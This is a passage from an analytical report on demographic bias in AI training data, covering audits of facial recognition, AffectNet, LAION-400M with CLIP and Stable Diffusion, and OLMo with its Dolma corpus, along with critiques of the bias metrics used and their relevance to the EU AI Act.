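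All three audited companies (Microsoft, IBM and Face++) released updates within seven months. Raji and Buolamwini (2019) retested the products in *Actionable Auditing* and found that error rates for darker-skinned women had fallen by between 17.7 and 30.4 percentage points. They also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered, and these misclassified 31.4% and 22.5% of darker-skinned women, respectively.

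The contrast suggests, but does not prove, that publishing the results pushed the audited companies to act. The first audit has no figures for Amazon and Kairos, so we cannot calculate how fast they were improving without being audited.

The evidence that better data caused the improvement is even weaker. Microsoft reported that it had expanded and revised its training and benchmark data, begun collecting new data with a focus on skin tone, gender and age, and improved the classifier. According to Biometric Update's *Microsoft retrains facial recognition AI to better recognize gender across skin tones*, the company said these changes together reduced errors by up to 20 times for people with darker skin and nine times for women. Those totals don't show how much the new data contributed. The audit had measured only outputs, so each company could choose its own remedy.

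### Equal numbers with unequal expressions

AffectNet, a large collection of faces labelled by emotion, has nearly equal numbers of women and men but a strong association bias between gender and emotion. Women make up 50.5% of all its faces, but 60% of the happy ones and 28% of the angry ones.

Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and colleagues (2024), in *Less can be more*, used AffectNet to compare the two kinds of skew. They first equalised the numbers of men and women within each of seven emotions, then used this balanced data to make 88 training sets of about 117,000 images each. In one series, they varied the share of women from none to all in every emotion at once. In the other, they varied it in a single emotion and kept the rest even. They trained an image network on each set and measured its recall for each gender. Recall is the share of faces showing a given emotion that the model labels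 with that emotion.

| Change to the training data | Women's recall minus men's, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| No women in any emotion | −6 on average; −24 for anger, the largest gap |
| No men in any emotion | +7 on average |
| No women among angry faces only | −44 for anger |
| No men among angry faces only | +47 for anger |
| No women among neutral faces only | −69 for neutral |
| No men among neutral faces only | +76 for neutral |

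Removing women from only the angry faces hurt recognition of angry women more than removing them from the whole dataset did, although it deleted far fewer pictures. The researchers argue that a model trained only on men does not learn to use gender as a clue, so what it learns about men's expressions carries over fairly well to women. If women are missing only from the angry faces, looking female becomes a useful sign that a face is not angry.

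Skewed training data harms recognition of some categories more than others. In earlier experiments on the same collection, Dominguez-Catena, Paternain and Galar (2023), in *Metrics for Dataset Demographic Bias*, found that recall for happy women stayed above 85% in nearly every version of the data and fell below 40% only when the happy faces included no women. For anger, which is harder to recognise, recall changed steadily with the share of women. When they removed the same gender from both emotions, the model over-predicted other emotions for that gender, even though the data for those emotions were balanced. A single limit on skew for every category would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others.

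These experiments cover one task and use gender labels predicted by another model. But they measure both kinds of skew on the same images, and association bias had the much larger effect.

### Missing people, wrong labels and proxies

Adding people to the training data does not help when their labels are wrong. More records of Black patients would not have corrected the American health programme that Obermeyer and colleagues found to be biased in 2019, because it used health costs as a measure of health need.

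Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025), in *Underrepresentation, label bias, and proxies*, compared the causes directly. They used seven datasets popular in fairness research, five of ordinary records and two of medical images, and damaged the training data in controlled ways:

- For underrepresentation, they deleted 20, 80 or 100% of the disadvantaged group's records.
- For label bias, they changed 20, 80 or 100% of that group's favourable labels to unfavourable ones.
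- For proxies, they removed the feature most closely correlated with group membership, retrained the model, and repeated this until the remaining features no longer revealed the group. They did this at several levels of label bias.

The researchers did not change the test data. Their main measure was the gap in equal opportunity, the half of equalized odds that concerns people whose true label is favourable. The gap is the advantaged group's rate of favourable predictions among those people minus the disadvantaged group's.

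The table gives the average gap over ten runs. The last column is the AUC of a separate model that predicts a person's group from the other features, so a value near 1 means those features are strong proxies for group.

| Dataset and characteristic | Original gap | Whole group deleted | 20% of labels flipped | All labels flipped | Proxy strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult (income), gender | 0.08 | 0.21 | 0.21 | 0.55 | 0.93 |
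| Adult (income), marital status | 0.36 | 0.29 | 0.43 | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| COMPAS (reoffending), race | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.21 | 0.15 | 0.69 |
| Crime (local crime rates), race | 0.33 | 0.28 | 0.39 | 0.67 | 0.98 |
| Folktables (employment), race | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.09 | 0.68 |
| German (credit), age | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.10 | 0.25 | 0.79 |
| NIH (chest X-rays), gender | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.48 | 1.00 |
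| Fitzpatrick17k (skin images), skin type | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.16 | 0.28 | 0.89 |

Deleting the whole disadvantaged group widened the gap significantly in only two of the eight tests. Flipping a fifth of its favourable labels did so in four, and flipping all of them did so in six. The main exception is the Adult data, where deleting all the women did as much harm as mislabelling a fifth of the high-income women.

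Larrazabal and colleagues also used the NIH X-rays, and the two results are compatible. Both teams found that a model trained without women performs worse on women. In Ceccon and colleagues' study, deleting every woman from the training data widened the gap by five percentage points, while mislabelling every sick woman as healthy widened it by 47.

How much harm the flipped labels did depended on proxies, the features that reveal which group a person belongs to. A model can learn to treat a group worse only if it can tell who belongs to it. In Folktables and COMPAS, where the other features reveal race poorly, the flipped labels lowered the rate of favourable predictions for both groups, so the gap between them changed little. In Adult, where the features reveal gender well, most of the harm was to women, and removing the strongest proxies reduced it.

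Including a group in the training data can even widen the gap if the labels are bad. When a fifth of the labels were flipped, in six of the eight tests leaving the group out gave a smaller gap than including it, though only one of those six differences was larger than the variation between runs.

This matters for skin images because many developers label them by asking dermatologists to judge photographs. Daneshjou and colleagues had three dermatologists judge the DDI photographs. For common diseases, the dermatologists identified, by majority vote, 93% of the cancers on light skin but only 62% of those on dark skin. A developer who adds photographs of dark skin labeled this way makes the dataset more representative but also adds label bias.

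Ceccon and colleagues conclude that researchers overemphasise underrepresentation in training data, but they warn against using this result as an excuse to neglect inclusion. Five of their seven datasets consist of ordinary records, where the same features may predict the outcome similarly for everyone, which is less likely for images of bodies that look different. Ceccon and colleagues also suggest that developers prioritise testing over training when well-labelled records from disadvantaged groups are scarce, since a reliable test can reveal a disparity from any cause.

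### A data bias profile for the AI Act

Ceccon and colleagues propose that developers describe each dataset with a data bias profile, which could also help them document their compliance with the AI Act. It has three measures:

- *Representation difference* is the advantaged group's share of the records minus the disadvantaged group's share.
- *Separation difference* is meant to detect label bias. The developer trains a model on the dataset and checks whether it distinguishes favourable from unfavourable records less well for the disadvantaged group. The measure averages two differences in AUC, one from comparing records within each group and one from comparing records across groups.
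- *Proxy strength* is the AUC of a model that guesses group membership from the other features.

A developer can calculate all three measures without outside data, but has to know each person's group. For ethnicity, a provider in the EU would therefore have to meet the conditions of Article 4a. When the researchers added each kind of bias to their datasets, the matching measure generally rose and the other two stayed roughly level, except in COMPAS, where the separation difference barely changed when they added wrong labels.

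The profile can also help a developer choose a remedy. In the Adult dataset, with marital status as the protected characteristic, the profile showed strong proxies and signs of label bias. Removing the feature most closely tied to marital status made the model much fairer. Folktables had weak proxies, and the same step made almost no difference. Article 10 gives no guidance on which measure suits which bias.

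The profile has no thresholds yet, so providers can use it to rank datasets but not to determine whether one is acceptable. It also cannot always distinguish skewed labels from a real difference between groups. A high separation difference might mean that assessors scored women unfairly low, or that the available features predict women's performance less well.

The health programme would be a hard case for the separation difference. Its model was equally accurate about both groups' costs, so the within-group half of the measure would have been close to zero. The across-group half might have detected something, but it could also reflect a real difference in health. The researchers' other advice, to compare several possible target labels, would have worked better, because comparing patients' spending with their illnesses reveals the skew.

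## How well LAION-400M predicts bias in image models

Researchers can retrain a chest X-ray classifier many times on altered data, but few can do that with models trained on hundreds of millions of web pictures. Most evidence about those models therefore comes from comparing a dataset with a finished model. The most thorough comparison concerns LAION-400M, a public list of links to about 400 million web pictures, each with a caption taken from its web page.

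Two well-known kinds of model, CLIP and Stable Diffusion, learn from LAION's datasets. CLIP converts pictures and texts into lists of numbers and learns to make each picture's numbers close to those of its caption. Given a photograph and several possible captions, it can pick the closest caption, so it can sort pictures into categories that nobody trained it on. OpenAI trained the original CLIP on private data, but the OpenCLIP project has trained public versions on LAION's datasets. Stable Diffusion generates pictures from a written prompt.

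### Labelling 200 million people

LAION-400M has no record of who appears in its pictures. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) added that information with software. Some links had stopped working, but the researchers recovered about nine-tenths of the pictures. An object detector drew a box around every person it found. They dropped boxes with a side under 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels became unreliable below that size. That left 199.9 million boxes in 107.5 million pictures.

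To label gender, the researchers had three vision-language models sort 3 million boxes into female, male, mixed and unclear. They kept 100,000 boxes, nearly all of which were given the same label by all three models, to train a classifier that labelled the rest. For race and ethnicity, they used seven categories and kept a training example only if the three models agreed and the caption contained a matching term, such as a country's name.

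The gender classifier agreed with the other models' labels on 97% of held-out boxes. On two collections labelled by people, it scored 95% and 90%. The race classifier scored about 87% on its held-out boxes.

Two people also labelled 648 of the pictures. They and the classifier never confused male with female, though the classifier sometimes guessed a gender from clothing when the people chose "unclear". For race, the researchers measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa averaged 0.64 between a person and the classifier and 0.65 between the two people, so the classifier agreed with a person about as well as another person did, though people often disagree about race. All the labels describe how someone looks to a viewer, not how they identify.

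### Skews in the pictures and captions

About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women, with the rest mixed or unclear. About 28% show people labelled white, roughly four times the share of the next largest group, people labelled Black. For more than half of the boxes, the classifier could not assign a race.

The researchers measured association bias using 63 crime-related words, such as "thief", "fraud" and "arrest". They compared each group's share of pictures captioned with those words to its share of the whole dataset.

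| Group | Change in share among crime-related captions |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

People labelled Middle Eastern therefore appear about three times as often as expected. The person shown could be a lawyer or a victim rather than a criminal, because the word list includes "prosecution" and "battery" and a caption describes the whole picture. CLIP learns from the pairing of image and caption in either case.

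Captions were also more often negative for some groups. Among captions that weren't neutral, 33% were negative for pictures of men, 21% for women and 40% for people labelled Middle Eastern.

A provider that examined its data this closely would have a strong case that it had met the AI Act's duty to look for bias. Girrbach and colleagues then tested how much such an examination reveals about the models.

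### Matching the dataset against CLIP and Stable Diffusion

They used 2,261 social roles, such as "sailor", "client" and "homeowner", from an earlier study of image searches, and 356 more general words, all with at least 100 captions. For each word, they took the pictures whose captions contained it, kept those that showed only women or only men, and calculated the share showing women. This share is the data bias for that word.

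For CLIP, they measured how close each word lies to pictures of women and to pictures of men:

d(word) = (mean similarity to women's pictures − mean similarity to men's pictures) / standard deviation of the similarities

A positive value means CLIP links the word more with women. The Stable Diffusion test used prompts like "A picture of a sailor" to generate up to 500 pictures per word, with a goal of 100 that showed exactly one person of clear gender. The share of women in those pictures measures the model's bias. Both versions of Stable Diffusion were trained on parts of LAION-5B, a larger successor to LAION-400M, so this test relies on the two datasets having similar associations.

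The researchers then fitted a straight line from data bias to model bias. These are the results for the social roles:

| Model | Pictures used to measure bias | Correlation | R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP | From LAION-400M | 0.84 | 0.71 |
| CLIP | From two other collections | 0.75 and 0.80 | 0.57 and 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.1 | Generated | 0.80 | 0.64 |
| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | Generated | 0.80 | 0.63 |

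The three CLIP results use the same model and word list, so the 14-point variation in R² comes only from the choice of test pictures. Twelve CLIP models showed the same trends. The fit was worse for the general words, probably because many of them are adjectives that often describe things other than people. Fitting a curve instead of a line raised R² by only one to three points.

The same analysis for race and ethnicity was inconclusive because too few of the words appeared often enough with people who were not white. The audit is therefore least informative about the groups that the dataset mostly leaves out.

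### R² as a forecast

Suppose somebody has to guess Stable Diffusion's share of women for each of the 2,261 roles and knows only the average over all of them. The best guess is that average every time. R² measures how much better the guesses become with the audit and the fitted line:

R² = 1 − Σ(yᵢ − ŷᵢ)² / Σ(yᵢ − ȳ)²

Here yᵢ is the model's actual bias for word i, ŷᵢ is the line's prediction and ȳ is the average bias. An R² of 0.64 means that the line's squared errors add up to 36% of what they would be if we predicted the average for every word. The typical error scales with the square root of that total, so it is still 60% as large. The line ranks words well from most male to most female, but its prediction for any one word can be far off.

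The abstract of the conference version, Girrbach (2026), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, describes 60–70% of the models' gender bias as "linearly explained" by the data. A reader could easily conclude that balancing the data would remove 60–70% of the bias. That does not follow, because R² concerns only the differences between words. An invented example with a perfect fit makes this clear:

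| Occupation | Women in the data | Women in generated pictures | Line's prediction if the data were 50% women |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plumber | 20% | 0% | 20% |
| Lawyer | 50% | 20% | 20% |
| Nurse | 80% | 40% | 20% |

The line passes through all three points, so R² is 1. Before balancing, the generated pictures for the three occupations are 50, 30 and 10 percentage points away from an even split, an average of 30. After balancing, every occupation is 30 points away. Balancing removes the differences between occupations but leaves the average distance from an even split unchanged. Even this result assumes that the line would still hold after the data changed.

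As in this example, Stable Diffusion drew mostly men for many words that appear mostly with women in LAION-400M, and CLIP tended to link words that appear about equally with men and women to men. Models trained on balanced counts may therefore still lean towards men in general.

A low R² can be just as misleading, because the data could still be the cause of a model's skew. Nearly all the crime words lean male in both the dataset and CLIP, yet the regression line fits them poorly. Girrbach and colleagues attribute the poor fit to the small number of words (59). The narrow range probably matters too, because words that all skew in the same direction leave little variation to predict.

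A model can also learn a bias about a word indirectly. If "boss" often appears near "executive", and "executive" appears mostly with men, a model may link "boss" with men regardless of how often "boss" itself appears with men.

### Captions that differ from prompts

The result of an audit also depends on which captions the auditor counts. A model amplifies a bias when its output is more skewed than its training data. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, examined how much of Stable Diffusion's apparent amplification comes from differences between its training captions and the prompts used to test it.

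They chose 62 occupations and wrote four prompts, such as "A photo of the face of an engineer". For each occupation, they generated 500 pictures per prompt and sampled 500 training pictures whose captions named the occupation. If G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the training pictures, amplification is

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

Women made up 25% of the engineers in the training pictures but 10% of those the model generated, an amplification of 15 points. The captions account for this gap. Women were 40% of the engineers whose captions mentioned gender but only 10% of those whose captions did not, and the prompts did not mention gender either. Caption writers seem to state a person's gender more often when it is unexpected. They did so for 68% of female mechanics and 30% of male mechanics.

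The researchers then made the comparison fairer in steps:

| Training captions used for comparison | Average amplification, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| All that name the occupation | 12.57 |
| Those without gender words | 8.66 |
| Those most similar to the prompts | 6.76 |
| Those most similar to the prompts, without gender words | 4.35 |
| All, with the captions themselves used as prompts | 0.68 |

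Better matching removed about two-thirds of the apparent amplification without any change to the model. The last figure understates amplification, because many of those captions state a gender and the model nearly always drew the gender stated. For captions without gender words, amplification was 2.05 points. Seshadri and colleagues also excluded occupations whose majority gender differed between the data and the output, so their results don't cover the words for which Girrbach and colleagues found mostly women in the data and mostly men in the generated pictures.

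The explanation matters for rules about training data, though it does not help somebody who asks for an engineer and still gets a man nine times out of ten. A provider that counts all the engineers in its dataset finds that 25% are women and could raise that to 50% by adding pictures captioned "female engineer". The count would then look fair, but the prompt "engineer" might produce the same pictures as before. Seshadri and colleagues did not test such a change.

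The wording of the prompt also affects the gender of the people in the images. "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. A single figure for the share of women among attorneys in the dataset cannot predict both results. Stable Diffusion also uses CLIP's text component, which OpenAI trained on its private data, so some of the bias may come from text that no audit of LAION covers.

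### Choosing between datasets

A developer may want to know which of several datasets will produce the least biased model. *Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter and colleagues, 2025) compared 131 CLIP models, with 102 million to 5 billion parameters, trained on 26 datasets. The researchers ran 26 association tests on each model. A typical test measures whether a model places European American names closer to pleasant words than it places African American names.

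The researchers then used a regression to separate the effects of the dataset, the model's design, its size and the number of training pictures. Only the dataset had a statistically significant effect. The baseline was CC12M, a dataset whose makers had replaced people's names with a generic marker. Models trained on LAION's datasets scored 0.33 higher on the bias scale than those trained on CC12M. Models trained on DFN, whose makers used a neural network to select high-quality pairs of pictures and captions, scored 0.61 higher than the CC12M models, the largest difference.

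Ghate and colleagues conclude that filtering data for quality tends to increase bias, probably because the filters don't account for how groups are represented. This would be a problem for Article 10, which asks for data as free of errors as possible. By removing badly captioned pictures, a developer could make a model more accurate but its associations more biased.

The evidence for that conclusion is weaker than it looks because eight of the 26 tests have nothing to do with people. They compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons, and a model counts as biased if it associates flowers with pleasantness more than it does insects. Models that were more accurate on other tasks tended to score higher on these tests, with correlations from 0.44 to 0.82. A filter that made models more accurate could therefore raise the combined score without changing how they represent any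 social group. The link with accuracy was much less consistent in the tests on people, and for gender it was negative in two of the four combinations of pictures and text.

There may also be no single least biased dataset. Girrbach and colleagues cite an audit by Al Sahili and colleagues that compared CLIP models of equal size, each trained on 400 million image-text pairs. The model trained on LAION-400M had more gender bias, while the one trained on OpenAI's private data had more racial bias.

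### A larger dataset and the label "criminal"

Researchers disagree about the effect of adding more data. Ghate and colleagues found no significant effect of dataset size on their combined score. Wolfe, Dangol and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI*, found that dataset size predicts how closely CLIP's biased impressions of faces resemble people's in structure.

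Birhane, Dehdashtian and colleagues (2024), in *The Dark Side of Dataset Scaling*, tested models trained on LAION-400M and on LAION-2B, which has about two billion pairs. They used 597 standardised portraits of people who had stated their own race and gender. Each model matched every portrait to the best of eight captions: "a photo of a human being", four that named animals, and three that used "thief", "criminal" or "suspicious person". The table shows how often two of the model designs matched portraits of men to the "criminal" caption.

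| Men | Smaller model (ViT-B-32), LAION-400M | Smaller model, LAION-2B | Larger model (ViT-L-14), LAION-400M | Larger model, LAION-2B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 99% | 80% | 12% | 77% |
| Latino | 98% | 51% | 2% | 71% |
| White | 89% | 33% | 8% | 61% |
| Asian | 89% | 10% | 0% | 29% |

When trained on the larger dataset, the smaller model chose "criminal" less often for every group and the larger model chose it more often. Birhane and colleagues attribute the rise to the dataset's size, but LAION's makers had also accepted looser matches between pictures and captions for the larger collection, and the training runs may have differed in length and other settings. They acknowledge that such settings probably mattered, and that a different choice of captions could reverse the results.

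*Into the LAION's Den* (Birhane, 2023) audited captions and reported that hateful content increased by nearly 12% from LAION-400M to LAION-2B. A forecast of worse models based on that increase would have been correct for the larger design but not for the smaller one. Even for LAION-400M alone, no audit could have produced a single figure that was correct for every model trained on it, because one labelled 99% of Black men as criminals and another labelled 12%.

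The order of the groups was easier to predict than the rates at which models labeled them criminals. Girrbach and colleagues found that Black people appear with crime-related captions more often than expected and white people less often, and Black men received the label most often in all four columns. But nothing in their audit suggests that a model would call 89% of white men criminals.

An audit can still show developers what to test. In LAION-400M, people labelled Middle Eastern had by far the strongest association with crime-related captions, but the portrait collection has no Middle Eastern category, so Birhane and colleagues could not test how the models label this group.

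## Gender and occupation from the Dolma text corpus to OLMo's answers

OLMo's training text is public, so researchers can compare the model with its own training data instead of a related dataset. *How far can bias go?* (Thaler, Köksal and colleagues, 2024) was the first paper to make this comparison for the first OLMo, a 7-billion-parameter model, and Dolma, its pretraining corpus of about three trillion tokens. They measured how often women appear with each of 220 occupations in Dolma and in texts written by the base model (pretrained only) and two instruction-tuned versions. The base model followed the corpus closely but wrote about women even less. Instruction tuning raised the share of women well above the corpus's level, but manual trades stayed mostly male.

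### Counting gendered words near occupations

For each occupation, Thaler and colleagues sampled 100,000 Dolma documents that name it. They then looked for gendered words in the sentences that mention the occupation. The male list has 15 words, including "he", "husband" and "uncle", and the female list follows the same pattern.

Only 28 of the 220 occupations appeared more often with female words than with male ones. Most of the 28 involve care, housework or support, and "homemaker" had the highest female share, at 84.8%. In most occupations, women's share in Dolma was lower than their share of the American workforce. A corpus that matched the workforce would still have a strong association bias, but women would appear in it more often.

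These counts measure how often gendered words appear near a job title in a sentence, not who does the job. "The surgeon's wife said she was tired" adds two female words to the count for surgeons. "Secretary" can mean a cabinet minister, and "judge" can be a verb. The researchers replaced some gendered job titles, such as "spokesman", but kept "headmaster" and "waiter", which writers seldom use for women.

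Even so, rough counts can measure something that affects a model. Nadkarni and colleagues swapped pronouns in every OLMo 2 training document that mentioned a chosen profession, without checking whom the pronouns referred to, and the model's gender gap still shrank.

### A score for distance from an even split

Thaler and colleagues summarise the skew with a measure called stereotypical association (STA). It uses total variation distance, which is half the sum of the differences between two distributions. If p is the female share of the gendered words near an occupation, its distance from an even split is

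½ × (|p − 0.5| + |(1 − p) − 0.5|) = |p − 0.5|

For "homemaker", that is |0.848 − 0.5| = 0.348. STA averages this distance over all occupations, so it ranges from 0 (every occupation evenly split) to 0.5 (every occupation entirely male or entirely female). Dolma scores 0.25, the same as a corpus in which every occupation has a 75–25 split.

The score doesn't show whether an occupation leans female or male, so one with 15.2% female words would also get 0.348. The scores for whole sectors seem to combine a sector's occupations before measuring the distance, which lets occupations that lean male cancel out those that lean female. This apparently happens in cleaning, which scores only 0.02 in Dolma. One of its four occupations is "homemaker", which would by itself bring an average of the four distances to about 0.09.

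### Prompts and responses

A base model only continues text, so the researchers gave it openings such as "On a typical day, the plumber". They gave the tuned models requests, such as to describe the profile of a person who works as a plumber. Each model got 23 prompts, of which 13 were neutral, five described a good worker and five a bad one. With four sampling settings and 50 responses for each combination, that would make

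220 × 23 × 4 × 50 = 1,012,000 responses per model,

or just over 3 million for the three models. Thaler and colleagues report a total of over 16 million, which these settings do not account for. A response counted as being about a woman if its gendered words were all female, and about a man if they were all male. The researchers discarded responses with both kinds or neither.

The two tuned models are OLMo SFT, which was trained to imitate example answers, and OLMo Instruct, which is OLMo SFT trained further on pairs of better and worse answers.

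| | Dolma | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average distance from an even split (STA) | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Average change in women's share from Dolma, in percentage points | – | −8.5 | +10.5 | +27.1 |

The second row is the study's measure of amplification. If Tₒ is the percentage of women for occupation o in the corpus and Gₒ the percentage in the model's responses, it is

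(1/N) × Σ (Gₒ − Tₒ), summed over all N occupations

A positive value means only that the share of women is higher in the model's answers than in the corpus, but Thaler and colleagues call it amplification of bias. If 10% of carpenters were women in the corpus and 30% in the model's answers, that would count as amplification, although the model would be less skewed than the corpus.

Opposite errors can also cancel out in a signed average. Suppose women make up 20% of plumbers and 80% of nurses in a corpus, and a model trained on it writes only about male plumbers and female nurses. The share of women changes by −20 points for plumbers and +20 points for nurses, so the average change is zero, even though the model follows both stereotypes without exception. The measure that Seshadri and colleagues used for image models compares distances from 50%, so it would give +20 points for each occupation.

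Subtracting Dolma's STA score from each OLMo model's score gives the average change in distance from an even gender split. The base model is 10 points further away than Dolma, and SFT is 4 points closer. Instruct is as skewed as Dolma on average, but its answers include far more women, and many occupations that lean male in the corpus lean female in its answers.

The sizes are approximate. The unweighted average of the study's 22 sector figures for Instruct is 33 points, not 27, and the paper's two measures sometimes imply different shares of women for the same sector.

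### More women, but not in every job

Thaler and colleagues report a strong correlation between the share of women in Dolma and in the base model's responses, whatever the prompt or sampling setting. The correlation was moderate to low for the tuned models. The changes by sector help explain the drop.

| Sector | Base model | SFT | Instruct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installation and repair | −14.1 | −3.4 | +7.1 |
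| Construction and extraction | −7.3 | +4.9 | +10.0 |
| Transportation | −11.2 | +2.6 | +22.2 |
| Cleaning | +2.7 | +11.2 | +29.3 |
| Architecture and engineering | −7.1 | +20.7 | +50.9 |
| Life and social science | −5.4 | +31.6 | +51.8 |

The figures are percentage-point changes from women's share in Dolma. Tuning raised that share far more in science and engineering than in manual work. The sector scores, converted back into shares, show that women's share of the gendered words in architecture and engineering rose from about 19% in Dolma to about 70% in Instruct's responses. Transportation started slightly higher, at about 20%, but rose only to about 44%. Construction rose from 13% to 27%.

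The corpus's ranking of occupations carried over only in part. Construction and repair stayed at the male end and care and cleaning at the female end, but several professions moved from one side to the other. Examining Dolma would have helped predict the base model's behavior, but it would have been a poor guide to how Instruct describes engineers.

### Other explanations for the change

The base and tuned models received different prompts, so the jump in women's share between them may reflect the prompts as well as the tuning. Even in the same model, a request for a personal profile may lead to more answers about women than an unfinished sentence about a plumber's day. Prompt type and sampling setting explained less than 3% of the variation in women's share within each model. But no model received both unfinished sentences and requests, so this result can't rule out a difference between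 the two formats. The shift from SFT to Instruct is better evidence of tuning's effect because both models received the same prompts.

Discarding responses could also distort the shares. If a tuned model answered 50 requests about carpenters with 40 profiles that never mention gender, eight about women and two about men, the method would record 80% women, even though the model usually leaves gender open. One of the prompts asks the model to write about itself as a worker, which could lead it to use "I" instead of "he" or "she". The method would also drop a profile of a nurse that mentions her husband.

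All the evidence linking Dolma to the models is also correlational, so it cannot show how much the base model would change if someone balanced the gendered words.

### The same question in OLMo 3

Gadhia, Hoyle and Stańczak (2026), in *Analyzing Occupational Gender Bias across the LLM Training Lifecycle*, followed a newer 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo 3, through three stages of tuning: example answers, preference pairs and reinforcement learning. They asked for stories about workers in 15 occupations without giving a gender, and collected 9,600. They used another language model, rather than pronoun counts, to classify the main character's gender. Its labels were right 90.5% of the time on a separate set of stories with a stated gender. Pronoun counts would have missed many characters, since 15.9% of those stories were in the first person without gendered pronouns.

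The odds of a female character were 2.31 times the base model's after training on the example answers, 2.77 times after the preference pairs and 3.14 times after reinforcement learning. Occupation mattered much more. Compared with the odds for an artist, those for other occupations ranged from 0.006 times as high for a carpenter to 8.21 times as high for a secretary.

Tuning can raise the share of women in every occupation without changing how the occupations rank by that share. The table applies the final odds ratio, 3.14, to three invented starting shares.

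| Occupation | Women before tuning | Women after tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Mechanic | 5% | 14% |
| Scientist | 50% | 76% |
| Nurse | 90% | 97% |

The average share of women rises from 48% to 62%, and the order of the occupations stays the same. The average distance from an even split grows from 28 to 36 percentage points, because scientists and nurses move away from it by more than mechanics move towards it. A check of only the overall share of women would record an improvement.

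The regression behind those odds ratios assumes that tuning multiplies the odds equally in every occupation, so it can't show whether the order of occupations persisted. The evidence that it did comes from the rates for each occupation, where male-dominated jobs remained the least likely to have female characters at every stage. But 15 occupations are too few to rule out a reordering like the one in the first OLMo.

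Gadhia and colleagues also used different prompts for the base and tuned models, and the largest step, from the base model to the first tuned one, coincides with that change. The prompt stayed the same for the later steps, but their confidence intervals overlap widely (1.72 to 3.11 after tuning on example answers and 2.14 to 4.62 at the end), so a steady rise after the first stage is uncertain.

The first OLMo's base model wrote about women less often than their share of the workforce would suggest, whereas OLMo 3's base model wrote about them more often than that share for nearly all of the 84 job titles the researchers screened. The researchers did not count occupations in OLMo 3's pretraining text, so the cause is unknown.

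In the example answers used for tuning, female words were 7.7% more common than male ones overall, but mentions of the 15 occupations were mostly male. Neither pattern explains why the odds of a female character more than doubled after tuning. A developer who checked that dataset for links between gender and occupation would have expected more men in those jobs, but the tuned model produced more women.

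### Stereotyped sentences in OLMo 2 and Pythia

The link between corpus and pretrained model has held up better. *Tracing LLM Bias across Training* (Yahia, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 780 checkpoints from OLMo 2, Pythia (an older open model family) and a set of models trained on different data. It used two collections of paired sentences covering gender, race, religion and other characteristics. In one pair, the first sentence describes Italy as full of lazy people and the second describes it as full of diligent people. The bias score is the percentage of pairs in which the model gives the stereotyped sentence the higher probability, so 50% means no overall lean.

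For the corpus, they measured pointwise mutual information, which compares how often two words occur within 40 words of each other with how often they would by chance:

PMI(u, v) = log₂ [P(u, v) / (P(u) × P(v))]

In the example, they subtracted the score for "Italy" and "diligent" from the score for "Italy" and "lazy". They then tested whether the model showed a stronger stereotyped preference on pairs with a larger difference in the corpus, after adjusting for word frequency and sentence length. They found no link before training, but one appeared within the first 2,000 steps of pretraining in both OLMo 2 and Pythia. In OLMo 2, it largely remained after instruction tuning.

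Overall bias scores also changed little during tuning, even though women became much more common in OLMo's responses. The two kinds of test measure different things, so a model can write about women by default and still give a higher probability to sentences that match stereotypes. Lum and colleagues' results are a reason not to judge the stories by the sentence scores.

Yahia and colleagues also examined the internal activations of three model families. They added noise to the words naming a group, which weakened the stereotyped preference, then put the original activations back at one point at a time. Activations copied from the base model into the tuned model restored the preference about as well as the tuned model's own, and copying from the tuned model into the base model worked similarly. Tuning had apparently left the learned associations in a usable form.

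Work on other subjects is less consistent. In *SPAGBias*, Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) studied links between gender and 62 kinds of urban place, such as kitchens and sports fields. They report that these links persist from pretraining through instruction tuning and are much stronger than real-world differences. But *Voice, Bias, and Coreference* (2025) reports that speech-translation models did not closely follow each term's most common gender in their training data, so counting genders for each word would have predicted those models' output poorly.

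### Twenty-five versions of the training data

Yahia and colleagues also compared 25 models with a billion parameters each that differed only in their pretraining data. This is closer to a test of what a dataset duty would do, although nobody had designed the datasets to reduce bias. Removing text from Reddit moved the gender scores closer to 50% on both sentence collections, but it moved the race scores in opposite directions. Mixing two corpora, Dolma and the web collection DCLM-Baseline, gave no steady trend:

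| Share of DCLM-Baseline | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bias score on StereoSet | 61.0% | 61.8% | 61.4% | 63.5% | 61.9% |

Some of these differences may be due to chance. Across ten smaller models trained on identical data with different random seeds, the overall scores had standard deviations of 1.2 points on one collection and 0.8 on the other. Scores for stereotypes about physical appearance varied by 19 points between seeds. A developer who trained one model on corrected data could easily mistake that variation for an effect of the correction.

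Repeating each run would separate the two, but few can afford to do that for large models. *Bias Dynamics in BabyLMs* (2026) proposes using very small language models instead and reports that they cut the graphics-processor time for a pretraining experiment from over 500 hours to under 30.

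## Balancing the training data in controlled tests and in CLIP

Rebalancing is the simplest correction a developer can make to skewed data. The developer drops some records, repeats others or gives them different weights until the groups count equally, without changing what any record contains. How much this helps depends on what the developer makes equal and how the skew arose.

### Equal headcounts and joint balancing

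Suppose an employer's records cover 100 male and 100 female applicants, and it hired 60 of the men and 30 of the women. The records have no representation bias, because the headcounts are equal, but they have a strong association bias, because men make up two-thirds of the people hired. A model that reproduces these decisions will recommend hiring 60% of the men and 30% of the women.

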